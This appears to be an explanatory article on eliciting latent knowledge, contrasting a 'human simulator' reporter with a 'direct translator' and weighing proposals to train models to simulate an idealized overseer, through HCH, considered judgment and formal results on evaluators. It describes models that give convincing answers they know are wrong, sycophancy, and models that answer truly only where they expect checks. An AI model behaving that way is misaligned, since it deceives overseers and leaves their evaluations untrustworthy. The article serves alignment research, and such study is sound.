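# Simulating an Idealized Human Overseer Instead of Reporting the Truth

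## The human simulator problem and the proposal to simulate a better human

Developers train a large language model first to predict text and then to produce answers that people approve of. In the second stage, people write sample answers or pick the better of two answers from the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards what they wrote or picked. Training on these comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model's overseer is the person or procedure whose judgments train or evaluate it, such as a paid rater, an expert with a checklist, or a second model that scores the first.

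An overseer can reward only what she recognises as good. She will reward a wrong answer as much as a right one if it convinces her, and she will reward a right answer she disbelieves less than the wrong answer she expected. This already happens to some extent with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user instead of telling the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. Several studies cited in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that some forms of sycophancy increase after RLHF. Hiring more raters may not help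 much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters work under shared conditions, so their biases may be correlated. If they are, checking whether raters agree with one another will miss the bias.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 strategy paper from Google DeepMind by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, counts a system as misaligned if it gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny but that it knows are incorrect. Such answers are harder to spot than flattery, which anyone but the person flattered can recognize fairly easily. Researchers call the task of getting such a system to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

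### The SmartVault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to defeat a clever thief, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted footage looks good to human evaluators.

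Some sequences end with a diamond on the screen but no diamond in the vault, for example because someone swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must still represent the tampering in some form, since otherwise it could not have forecast what the camera would show afterwards. Saying that the predictor "knows" about the tampering need only mean that this information is present in its computation and helps it predict well. The designers add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

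The reporter also needs training, and people supply the answers it trains on. Suppose careful developers use only easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, the human labelers can follow everything it does, any tampering it attempts is obvious, and the labelers never make a mistake. Christiano and colleagues describe two quite different reporters that would both score perfectly on these cases.

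One is the direct translator, which answers with what the model has worked out, put into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as being "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator looks up where the predictor places the diamond and reports the matching human category. The other is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and answers with what its human judges would believe after seeing them.

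The difference can be written down exactly. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives the human a model of the world consisting of possible histories *s*, a probability distribution *P* over them, and a function *O* that maps each history to the observations it would produce. The AI has its own versions, *s′*, *P′* and *O′*. Given a question *q* and observations *ω*, the two reporters compute:

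- Human simulator: Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))
- Direct translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *O′*(*s′*) = *ω*)))

The function *c* translates the AI's histories into the human's. The first line uses the human's model for inference and takes only the footage from the AI. The second line uses the AI's model for inference and the human's concepts only to phrase the result.

Now put the question about the pedestal to both reporters in three situations.

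| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops a clumsy robber | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| In use: a robber hacks the camera, then takes the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

The first and third situations produce the same footage, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, as Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* notes of such pairs. The two reporters give the same answers on every training example, because the labelers could see what had happened in each one.

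Training could produce either the human simulator or the direct translator. If the labels are perfect, the two have the same training error, so the data does not favour either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a lay account, compares the outcome to a coin flip. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator does strictly better, since it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* raises the further worry that a model that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas translating its own representations into language may require new machinery. The same essay reports that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment instead expect a sufficiently capable model to generalise to honest answers, because honest answering is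 the more natural thing to learn. They could be right, but a perfect score on the easy cases would not be evidence for their view.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator problem lies in the reporter's structure and not in its motives, although the name misleadingly suggests a machine that wants to please. The reporter may simply have learned to reason about footage for itself, much as a person would, without consulting what the predictor has worked out. It would then fail on the hacked camera without intending to deceive anyone. The practical result is the same whether the fault lies in structure or motives, but the remedy might differ.

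### Truthful answers and honest answers

The direct translator is honest, which is different from being truthful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately. A model's answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* equals *y*. The answer is honest if the model believes it, meaning that, given what the model observes and its own picture of the world, no other value of *Y* is more probable than *y*.

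One of their examples is a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's instruments. Suppose the wind gauge is jammed at zero on a stormy day. If the model is unaware of the fault, "no wind" may well be an honest answer, though a false one. If the model has inferred the storm from its other readings but answers "no wind" because the person grading it will look only at the gauge, the answer is dishonest. On a calm day, a model can give a true but dishonest answer by repeating a correct reading that it believes is wrong.

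Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. For less capable or less informed models, the two can differ, and honesty is then the more reasonable requirement, because no system can be required to report facts it has no way of knowing. The human simulator aims for neither honesty nor truth, and its answers are right when its judges would be right.

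Friedl and colleagues prefer the term "evaluation simulator" because the thing simulated need not be human. Their example is a model that learns to tell correct computer code from faulty code using an engineer's labels. When code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, "is this correct?" and "would the engineer pass this?" have different answers, even though every training label fitted both questions. The evaluator could equally be a committee, a test suite, or an engineer with a month to review the code. This suggests that if the model is going to simulate some judge, perhaps developers can arrange for it to be a very good one.

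### The proposal as an argument

An idealized overseer is an overseer improved in some stated way, such as having more time, more evidence, greater skill, better tools, or freedom from a known bias. Her judgments may never actually be collected. The proposal accepts that the model will simulate somebody, and aims for it to simulate this overseer instead of the actual rater. The idea has been around for some time. *Humans consulting HCH*, for example, describes a person who can consult machine imitations of herself, each of which can do the same, and offers this as a precise if problematic model of "a human's enlightened judgment".

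1. Training can make the simulated judge an idealized one.
2. The model can predict that judge well.
3. That judge's verdicts are right, or near enough, on the questions that matter.

Conclusion: it is acceptable for the model to simulate its judge instead of reporting what it has itself worked out.

All three premises are needed. If the first fails, the model may keep predicting the tired rater who supplied the labels, even if it could predict a wise judge. If the second fails, the model tries to predict the wise judge but does so inaccurately. If the third fails, the model predicts the wise judge accurately, but the judge's answer is wrong.

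The first premise is difficult to meet because the labels come from actual people. Wherever the idealized judge would overrule the rater, the label records the rater's judgment, so ordinary training favours the rater on exactly the examples that could distinguish the two. Removing the errors does not fully solve this. Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect feedback on a model's behaviour cannot by itself guarantee an honest model. Developers therefore need either labels from a better procedure or some further way to indicate which judge they mean.

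Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attempt the latter in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They attach to each training example a description of its evaluator, flaws included, then substitute a description of an ideal evaluator when the model is used. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on political writing labelled with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked for "unbiased" output. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same material without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the gain, so the model was evidently using their content. The original model, before any slanted training, scored 82.0%, though it also refused more often. The method therefore undid part of the damage from the slanted training but did not produce a better judge than the original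 model.

The second premise requires the model to be good at predicting someone it may never have observed. A model can predict what a hurried rater will think of the vault footage from what it has learned about hurried raters, but to predict what an investigator would think after inspecting the camera's wiring and searching the robber's van, it has to work out what she would find there. Much of the proposal's appeal is that this draws on knowledge the ordinary human simulator leaves unused. At the limit, a judge who had seen and understood everything the model represents, and who reasoned as well from it, would reach the same conclusions as the model, so the human simulator and the direct translator would give identical answers. The proposal in effect relies on some judge short of this limit being good enough, and on the model being able to predict her.

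A second experiment by Harris and colleagues bears on the bet less than it first appears. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for correcting a wrong answer was always 1, while the reward for agreeing with one varied with the evaluator's stated "suggestibility", from 0.5 to 1.5. When later asked to satisfy an evaluator of suggestibility zero, a level absent from training, the model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels. That 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, three of which never lost the original model's habit of agreeing. More importantly, under the basic reward rule, any evaluator below 1 already rewarded correction more than agreement, so the model had been trained on the behaviour the new evaluator wanted, and the task needed only arithmetic it already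 knew. Simulating an overseer who understands more than anyone in the data would be considerably harder.

The third premise requires different things for factual and evaluative questions. Whether the diamond is in the vault is a factual question, and the answer does not depend on what any judge would say, so the judge's verdict is valuable only to the extent that it is accurate. Whether it would be better to sell the diamond and give the money away is an evaluative question, and some philosophers hold that a suitable judge's verdict is part of what makes an answer to such a question correct. A judge might therefore be good enough for one kind of question but not the other.

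Christiano and colleagues come close to this position. For facts, they want the direct translator, and they argue that even a much improved human judge can be fooled. For values, they sketch a scheme in which someone picks the person she would most trust to decide, either a future version of herself or someone else. That delegate picks another, and so on down a long chain, and the AI acts on its prediction of what the last delegate would favour. This scheme simulates a better judge, but at each step the person choosing relies on honest answers about what has happened to the candidates. On their account, then, the simulated judge of values needs an honest reporter of facts.

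### A case in which the argument works

Suppose a bank wants to know which of a thousand borrowers have seriously misstated their accounts. A full audit of each borrower would take a team several weeks, so the bank trains a model to read a borrower's ledgers and predict what an auditor would conclude after a full audit.

All three premises are reasonably well supported here. The bank has files from past audits, so the labels come from the thorough procedure rather than a clerk's quick look at the balance sheet. It can test the model's skill by commissioning full audits of a few randomly chosen borrowers and comparing the results. Auditors check invoices, count stock and ask other banks to confirm balances, so their conclusions usually match the real state of the books. The bank would have relied on the audit anyway, so a good prediction of it provides most of the benefit at a small part of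 the cost. It makes little difference whether the model has reported its own view of the borrower.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a related arrangement for data labeling. A model proposes a label for each item, such as whether a news article leans left, right or centre, and gives a confidence score. A human annotator checks some of the items, and her labels replace the model's on those items. The method limits the error rate even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. But an "error" here means a disagreement with the reference human label, so the third premise holds by definition. The bank cannot define error as disagreement with the auditor, because a borrower who forges the letters confirming its balances may pass a full audit, and a model that predicted the auditor perfectly would pass that borrower too.

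## What makes an overseer idealized

Even a full audit could be improved. The auditor could take longer, ask outsiders for documents, or stop depending on the company for her fee. These changes could lead her to different conclusions, so the instruction "simulate an idealized overseer" is incomplete unless it specifies which improvements to make.

We can treat an overseer as a function O(*q*, *e*, *r*) that takes a question *q*, evidence *e* and resources *r*, and returns a verdict. The resources include her time, her tools and any copies of her that share the work. Her reasoning skill, incentives and values are part of O itself, because they determine what she concludes from the evidence.

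Suppose a slot machine manufacturer asks a bank for a £500,000 loan. The loan officer has twenty minutes and a copy of the accounts, and she earns a commission on every loan she approves. Profits are rising, so she says yes. Here is what might happen if the bank improved her in one respect at a time.

| Improvement | What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More time (*r*) | She spends a week on the accounts and finds that last year's profit came from selling a building | No |
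| More evidence (*e*) | She sees a casino chain's signed order for the next five years | Yes, and she would lend more |
| Better reasoning (O) | She asks what the company would earn in a bad year | Yes, but only half the sum |
| More copies (*r*) | Each copy looks into one customer, and together they find that a single buyer accounts for most sales | Yes, if that buyer guarantees the loan |
| AI tools (*r*) | A model compares 10,000 past loans and finds that one in five similar companies defaulted | Yes, at a higher interest rate |
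| No bad incentives (O) | She loses her commission and notices how thin the file is | Not until the company sends more documents |
| Different values (O) | She believes that banks should not finance gambling | No, whatever the accounts show |

The improvements also interact. After a week with only the accounts, the officer refuses the loan, but with the casino's order as well she might well approve it. Giving a judge more of one resource can therefore move her further from the verdict she would reach with more of everything. If she had every improvement except the new values, her verdict would probably stabilize, because they all help her find out whether the company will repay. New values change what she is trying to decide, and whether they are an improvement at all is an evaluative question.

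Even "more time" is ambiguous. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans defines a slow judgment as one that takes a long time because the person reasons in many steps, thinks about how to reason, runs experiments or talks to experts. Experiments and experts supply new evidence, so a developer who wants the same judge with a month to think has to decide whether she may gather such evidence or only reason about what she already knows.

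### Considered judgment

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report on the SmartVault, precisely defines a judge with very large resources. He wants a function J that returns the right answer to any question, because a machine could then compute J("What should the machine do?") and act on the answer. To define J, he imagines receiving a question Q and spending a few days on it before writing an answer. He may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to people. He also has an oracle that immediately answers any other question Q′ with whatever he would have written if he had started with Q′ and had the same amount of time and the same oracle.

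This is circular, but Christiano shows that at least one function J fits the definition. Let R[J] be the function that gives his answer to each question when J supplies the oracle's replies. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since he can always ask J and copy its answer. J is his considered judgment if J = R[J], which means that further reflection with J's help changes none of the answers. Questions and answers are files of at most a gigabyte, so there are finitely many of them, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a J exists if J may choose its answers at random.

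Chess shows why such a judge might be very good. To decide whether White can force a win from some position, Christiano would list White's legal moves and ask the oracle whether White wins from each resulting position. If any reply is yes, he answers yes. The oracle's replies come from the same procedure applied one move later, and so on down to positions that are already checkmate, where he can look at the board. As long as he prevents the game from looping, every answer is correct, although he never looks more than one move ahead. He can carry out a very long computation the same way, by performing one step and asking the oracle for the result of the rest.

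One objection Christiano raises is that a four-year-old with the same oracle would have worthless opinions about political economy, so a wiser being might think the same of the opinions adults form with it. He thinks adults may have passed a threshold, because they know to ask the oracle how to approach a question and have time to think about the reply. If they have not, he expects their considered judgment to be wrong in places but still much wiser than their current judgment.

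Another objection is that J = R[J] can have bad solutions. There might be an answer V so peculiar that anyone who reads it answers V to whatever question he was asked. A function that always returns V would then satisfy the definition. Christiano considers this extreme case unlikely, since he could answer some questions directly and would have no reason to reply with V. But the oracle also lets him search an enormous number of possible answers for the best one, and that search can find an answer that is persuasive but inaccurate. He hopes that very thorough checking would catch such answers. If it wouldn't, he would allow only questions that lead to simpler ones, so that no chain of them returns to the original question.

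Reflection also cannot replace evidence. Christiano's considered judgment about the exact weight of Mars would be inaccurate unless he had the relevant measurements or could collect them in a few days. He doubts that this matters, because the answer to a machine's query about what to do can be "run an experiment". That is a fair reply for a machine that has to choose an action, but it is less useful for the SmartVault's reporter, which has to state whether the diamond is there now. Someone who reflected forever on footage from a hacked camera could learn that the footage proves little, but not where the diamond had gone.

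### HCH and its variants

Christiano's HCH, a 2016 model of "enlightened judgment" in which a person consults imitations of herself, is a simpler version of the same idea. She has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the machine, so the chain of copies has no end. *Humans consulting HCH* doesn't specify who the human is or how long each copy has to think. In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth suggests treating HCH as a family of schemes that vary in those two settings. Harth adds that the time each person spends waiting for her copies to reply must not count toward her thinking time.

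Suppose, in a finite version, that each person has one hour and can ask five sub-questions, and that there are four levels below the person at the top. The tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 people and uses 781 person-hours, or about four and a half months of full-time work. If the top question is whether to lend to the slot-machine company, the sub-questions might include whether its profits will last and what its factory would sell for. The copy who gets the profits question might ask about each of the five largest customers. Four levels down, someone is checking whether one invoice matches one delivery note. The 625 people at the bottom, who make up 80% of the tree, have nobody to ask, so each needs a question she can answer in an hour.

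True HCH has no bottom level, which puzzled some early readers. If a person passes her question on, so will every copy of her, and nobody works on it. One commenter explained that the person needs a policy of answering the question if she can and otherwise splitting it into smaller ones. If she does not always move to smaller questions, the definition of HCH has several solutions, as the definition of considered judgment does. Christiano agreed, and added that anyone who worries about a bad solution has to rule it out.

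Since nobody can build HCH, Christiano also defined versions that depend on an actual algorithm or market:

- HCHᴾ is a predictor P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is what a reinforcement-learning algorithm A outputs when it tries to get the highest rating from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ. Traders bet on her answer, and she can read the market's forecasts on her sub-questions.

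HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. To build HCHᴾ, developers would let a person ask P sub-questions, record her final answer, and train P on the record. The person reads P's actual replies, including any mistakes. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being wrong and she needs five correct replies, she gets all five only about 77% of the time. Her mistaken conclusion may then become a sub-answer for someone else. P's prediction of HCH is a single guess about what an endless tree of perfect copies would conclude. If P has already learned that a theorem is true, it can predict that the tree would find a proof, even if no person working with P could produce one. Christiano therefore expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, though it is much easier to implement.

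No buildable version can be more capable than the predictor, algorithm or traders behind it. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCHᴬ can probably match its algorithm, while HCHᴾ and HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ probably fall short of their predictor and traders. He also sees a tension between capability and safety, because a cautious person who ignores any reply she cannot follow makes the whole system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

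How much the tree can do depends on what its members may send one another. In weak HCH, a person sends questions and receives answers in ordinary text, all short enough to read. In strong HCH, messages may also contain pointers, which are references to stored material that the reader can open piece by piece, and the person can send a follow-up to a copy that has already answered. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives the example of sorting a list with a million entries. The list is too long to send without pointers, but with them each worker needs to see only a few entries.

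This difference can be stated mathematically. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and its sequel, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, assume a perfectly trained model and a human who never errs on problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Under these assumptions, weak HCH can solve every problem in the class EXP, for which the time needed may grow exponentially with the question's length. In the proof, each copy works out a single step of a long computation. A copy asked about the billionth step asks other copies about the step before it and updates one symbol. Her message can stay short because one billion takes only ten digits to write. Strong HCH can solve every problem that a computer program could solve with unlimited time and memory, because a pointer can refer to a record of any length.

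These results show what the structure of the tree permits, which is far more than people could do inside it. A commenter on the earlier post notes that he cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Whether short thoughts add up to a long one

Researchers often use HCH as a stand-in for one person who thinks for an extremely long time. Alex Zhu describes it this way in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. One copy of the person makes some progress on a problem and hands it to another copy, who makes some more.

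The phrase "what she would conclude after thinking for 10,000 years" may not have a definite meaning. Nobody has thought for that long, and the phrase doesn't specify whether she has company, stays sane or keeps her values. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant argued that HCH gives the phrase an exact meaning, though with a drawback. People who imagine a friend thinking for 10,000 years tend to assume that she will still want roughly what she wants now. That assumption needs an argument for HCH, as it would for a real 10,000-year-old.

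Others in the discussion denied that HCH resembles long thought at all. One compared it to an infinite bureaucracy in which every official thinks briefly and delegates the rest. Defenders largely accepted this description. They said the comparison with long thought was only an aid to intuition, and that their case required the weaker claim that a large enough team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. In their example, a person with unlimited time could choose where to live by inspecting every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities. Because this problem divides easily into small tasks, many copies could do the same by each checking one feature of one neighbourhood and passing their findings up.

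Ought distinguishes two ways of combining workers who have fifteen minutes each. In iteration, each worker continues from the notes the previous one left. In recursion, each worker hands out sub-questions. Iteration looks more like one long train of thought, but each worker inherits only what her predecessor could write down and she has time to read. A person who had spent years on a subject would also have acquired habits and hunches that she could not put into notes.

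Zhu develops this point in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, famous for his sudden insights. In one story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a nested fraction) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, nearly all of which mathematicians have since confirmed, but he sees no reason to think it could have produced them. This is a worry for HCH because an AI might reason by similar intuitions and reach conclusions that no tree of short-lived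 workers could reach or assess.

One commenter replied to Zhu that the insight was less mysterious than the story suggests. The condition in the puzzle simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or equivalently (2*n* + 1)² − 8*x*² = 1. This is an instance of Pell's equation, which mathematicians usually solve with continued fractions. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could spot the equation within a minute, and that someone who has spent hundreds or thousands of hours in one area of mathematics starts to see such connections quickly. The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes that Ramanujan worked out every step.

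This makes Ramanujan easier to understand, but it only partly defends HCH. If his speed came from thousands of hours of practice, a worker with one hour could not acquire it. The tree would need to reach the same result another way, perhaps by trying many approaches that Ramanujan would have dismissed at a glance. Another commenter suspects that HCH would have to reverse-engineer an AI with such intuitions to work out why they succeed, and then reproduce the reasoning. That could take far more effort than the AI had spent, and Christiano's plans rely on the extra effort being small.

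Some defenders answer that HCH can use an intuition without reproducing it. If the AI's hunches have proved correct whenever someone checked them, a sensible person will also give some weight to the hunches that nobody can check. This works if the AI is honest, but fails if it gives true answers where it predicts people will check and false ones elsewhere. The AI's track record can't distinguish these cases, because the checked answers are correct in both.

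Zhu's FAQ argues more optimistically that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could find the proof in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. A sceptic will reject the ratios. If some ideas never occur to a person however long she thinks, no number of years will be enough.

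Christiano was asked about a finite tree with ten levels of people, each of whom has one day and ten queries. Such a tree would use about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. He guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

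Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more generally, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, that the scheme has many free variables and that he knows of no single setting of them under which all of it works. The time each worker gets may be an example. If each worker had ten years, she could become an expert, but nobody could afford to run the tree even once.

### Collectable and counterfactual judges

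Cost matters because a developer can check a prediction only against a verdict that somebody has actually reached. Some idealized overseers are collectable, meaning that developers can ask them a question and record the answer. The bank's auditor is one example, and the tree of 781 people is another if someone will pay for it. Others are counterfactual, meaning that developers can describe the judge but can't ask her anything. Examples include HCH and the loan officer as she would be without a bias that nobody has noticed.

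In an earlier version of *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano compares max-HCHᴬ with an algorithm that seeks the highest score from HCH itself. He thinks the second algorithm is much more likely to choose good actions. But conventional training cannot produce it, because nobody can supply the score HCH would have given, whereas a real person gives the rating for max-HCHᴬ.

Considered judgment falls between the two. Christiano proposes that a predictor answer 99% of questions by predicting what he would say. He answers the remaining 1% himself, using the predictor as an oracle, and the predictor learns from a log of his answers. The logged answers come from a real person using an imperfect oracle, and they match his considered judgment only if the predictor becomes perfect.

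The log also has to contain the right questions. If the 1% were files chosen at random, nearly all of them would be gibberish. A predictor could then get 99.999% of them right and still be wrong about every question anyone wanted to ask. Christiano would solve this by having the predictor also guess which questions will come up in use, and drawing the training questions from those guesses.

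## Which overseer the training labels select

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 short programs as correct or faulty, and a developer trains a model on her labels. She works quickly and never checks how a program handles 29 February. The model could learn to predict at least four things from these labels: the verdict she gave, the one she would have given when rested, the one she would have reached after a month with each program and good testing tools, or whether the program is correct.

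| Program | Her label | When rested | After a month | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Crashes at once | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Has a visible fault, but she reviewed it late on a Friday | Correct | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Fails only on 29 February | Correct | Correct | Faulty | Faulty |
| Fails because of an unknown flaw in the processor | Correct | Correct | Correct | Faulty |

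If the developer's 1,000 programs all either work or crash immediately, every column fits the labels perfectly. If they include the other kinds of program, only the column of her actual labels fits in every case.

### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues proved that perfect feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what influences what, with different symbols for facts, decisions and rewards. In the engineer's case, *Y* is whether the program is correct, *D* is the model's answer, *E* is the engineer's verdict, and *U* is the reward, which is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. Arrows into *D* and *E* show what the model and the engineer can each observe. A model is "robustly capable" on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest expected reward in each of them.

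The engineer makes a learnable mistake if, given what the model observes, her most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

argmax P(*E* = *y* | observations) ≠ argmax P(*Y* = *y* | observations)

If she makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable model gives her answer in those cases instead of the answer it believes. This is because the reward depends only on matching *E*, so the best answer is her most probable verdict. An earlier theorem implies that a sufficiently capable model has an accurate picture of the world, so it will believe a different answer when she is mistaken.

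This definition excludes some mistakes that have a clear pattern. Suppose the engineer starts checking for 29 February faults and catches 60% of them, and nothing the model can observe predicts which ones she misses. Her most probable verdict on a program with this fault is "faulty", so a model that gives its best guess of her verdict will be right about all such programs. If she caught only 40%, the model would be wrong about all of them.

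The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In every training situation, the same behaviour is then best whether the reward is for true answers or for agreement with her. If, for all the developers know, training could produce any robustly capable model, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Training may well reach some solutions much more easily than others, and the theorem gives no probabilities. A procedure that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000 could still be described as one that "may" produce a simulator. The result therefore rules out certainty based on behaviour alone, but it does not show that honest models are unlikely.

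The proof about learnable mistakes also assumes that the best answer depends on the facts and that giving it does not change them. The second assumption would fail if a prediction of default led a bank to withdraw a loan. The framework also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This excludes ontology mismatch, where a human concept has no counterpart in the model's representation of the world. Finally, the framework assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues admit that this is too optimistic, but a more confused evaluator would be unlikely to make the problem easier.

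### An idealized judge as the evaluator

Both theorems also apply to an idealized evaluator. Suppose the engineer actually spends a month on each program, and the developer uses her verdicts as labels. She may still predictably miss flaws in the processor, and a robustly capable model will then miss them too. Friedl and colleagues would call that model dishonest. Under the proposal, the model succeeds because it simulates the intended judge, and the remaining question is whether her verdicts are good enough.

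If the labels come from the hurried engineer, the theorem about learnable mistakes counts against the proposal. On a program that fails only on 29 February, a robustly capable model outputs her hurried verdict, even if it could perfectly predict the verdict she would reach after a month.

The developer could leave such programs out, but the remaining labels might fit all three engineers equally well. She could instead correct some of the labels. If 50 programs fail only on 29 February, a month-long review of 26 of them would make "faulty" the most probable label for the whole group, so the model's best guess would be right for all 50, including the 24 that nobody had reviewed again. This works only if the model can't tell which programs get the long review. If the reviewed programs were all written for banks, the model could learn to apply the strict standard to bank programs and the hurried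 standard to the rest.

### How much evidence 50 mistakes provide

The theorems compare the rewards that different answers earn, but they don't account for how plausible each judge was before any labels arrived. A Bayesian calculation can include this. Each hypothesis has a description length in bits, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. The calculation adds the number of bits needed to encode the labels under that hypothesis, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to them. The hypothesis with the smallest total is the most probable.

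Suppose the engineer passes all 50 programs that fail only on 29 February and labels the other 950 correctly. The hypothesis "actual engineer" predicts every label, so it needs no further bits. The hypothesis "idealized engineer plus noise" treats each label as the idealized verdict with a 5% chance of having been flipped. It needs:

50 × log₂(1/0.05) + 950 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 216 + 70 = 286 bits

The labels are therefore 2²⁸⁶ times more probable under the actual engineer than under the idealized one. The idealized engineer is more probable overall only if its description is more than 286 bits shorter.

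At eight bits a character, 286 bits is about 36 characters of text. The phrase "Never checks 29 February" takes 24 characters, or 192 bits. On this crude measure, a model that already represented the idealized engineer could represent the actual one by adding that phrase, which would take 94 fewer bits than treating her mistakes as noise. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the noise would take 2,864 bits, while the phrase would still take 192. Collecting more labels from the same person therefore strengthens the case for simulating her as she is.

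The advantage depends on how well the model can predict which labels are wrong. Here is the same calculation for 50 mistakes that fall in different places:

| Where the 50 mistakes fall | Bits for "actual engineer" | Bits for "idealized plus noise" | Advantage of "actual engineer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all 50 programs of a recognizable kind | 0 | 286 | 286 |
| On a random half of 100 such programs | 100 | 286 | 186 |
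| On a random tenth of 500 such programs | 234 | 286 | 52 |
| At random among all 1,000 | 286 | 286 | 0 |

If the mistakes are entirely random, the labels do not distinguish the two engineers, and whichever has the simpler description is more probable.

The row with 500 programs shows that simulating the actual engineer can be harmless. The labels still favour her by 52 bits, but even on those programs her verdict is right nine times in ten, so a model that gives her most probable verdict will be right every time. It would reproduce her mistakes only if it gave each verdict as often as she does.

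Human mistakes are unlikely to be purely random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a noisy measurement and divides its variation into a part due to the item, a part due to the annotator, and a residual that includes the annotator's inconsistency from one moment to the next. Only the residual resembles the noise in this calculation. A model could learn that one annotator is lenient or that a certain kind of question misleads people. Combining labels from many people might cancel one annotator's leniency, but not an error they all share.

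Whether real training follows this arithmetic is less clear. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study then measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have written. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer did not favor the correct solution in either case.

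This contrast fits the calculation, but another of Krestnikov's tests does not. A false rule with more arbitrary numbers takes more bits to describe, so the model should favour the truth more strongly. Krestnikov tried rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 such numbers, but the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov concludes that the experiments, though motivated by compression, do not establish it as the mechanism. The 286 bits measure how strongly the labels support each hypothesis, which may differ from what a network learns from them.

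### Mistakes and standards

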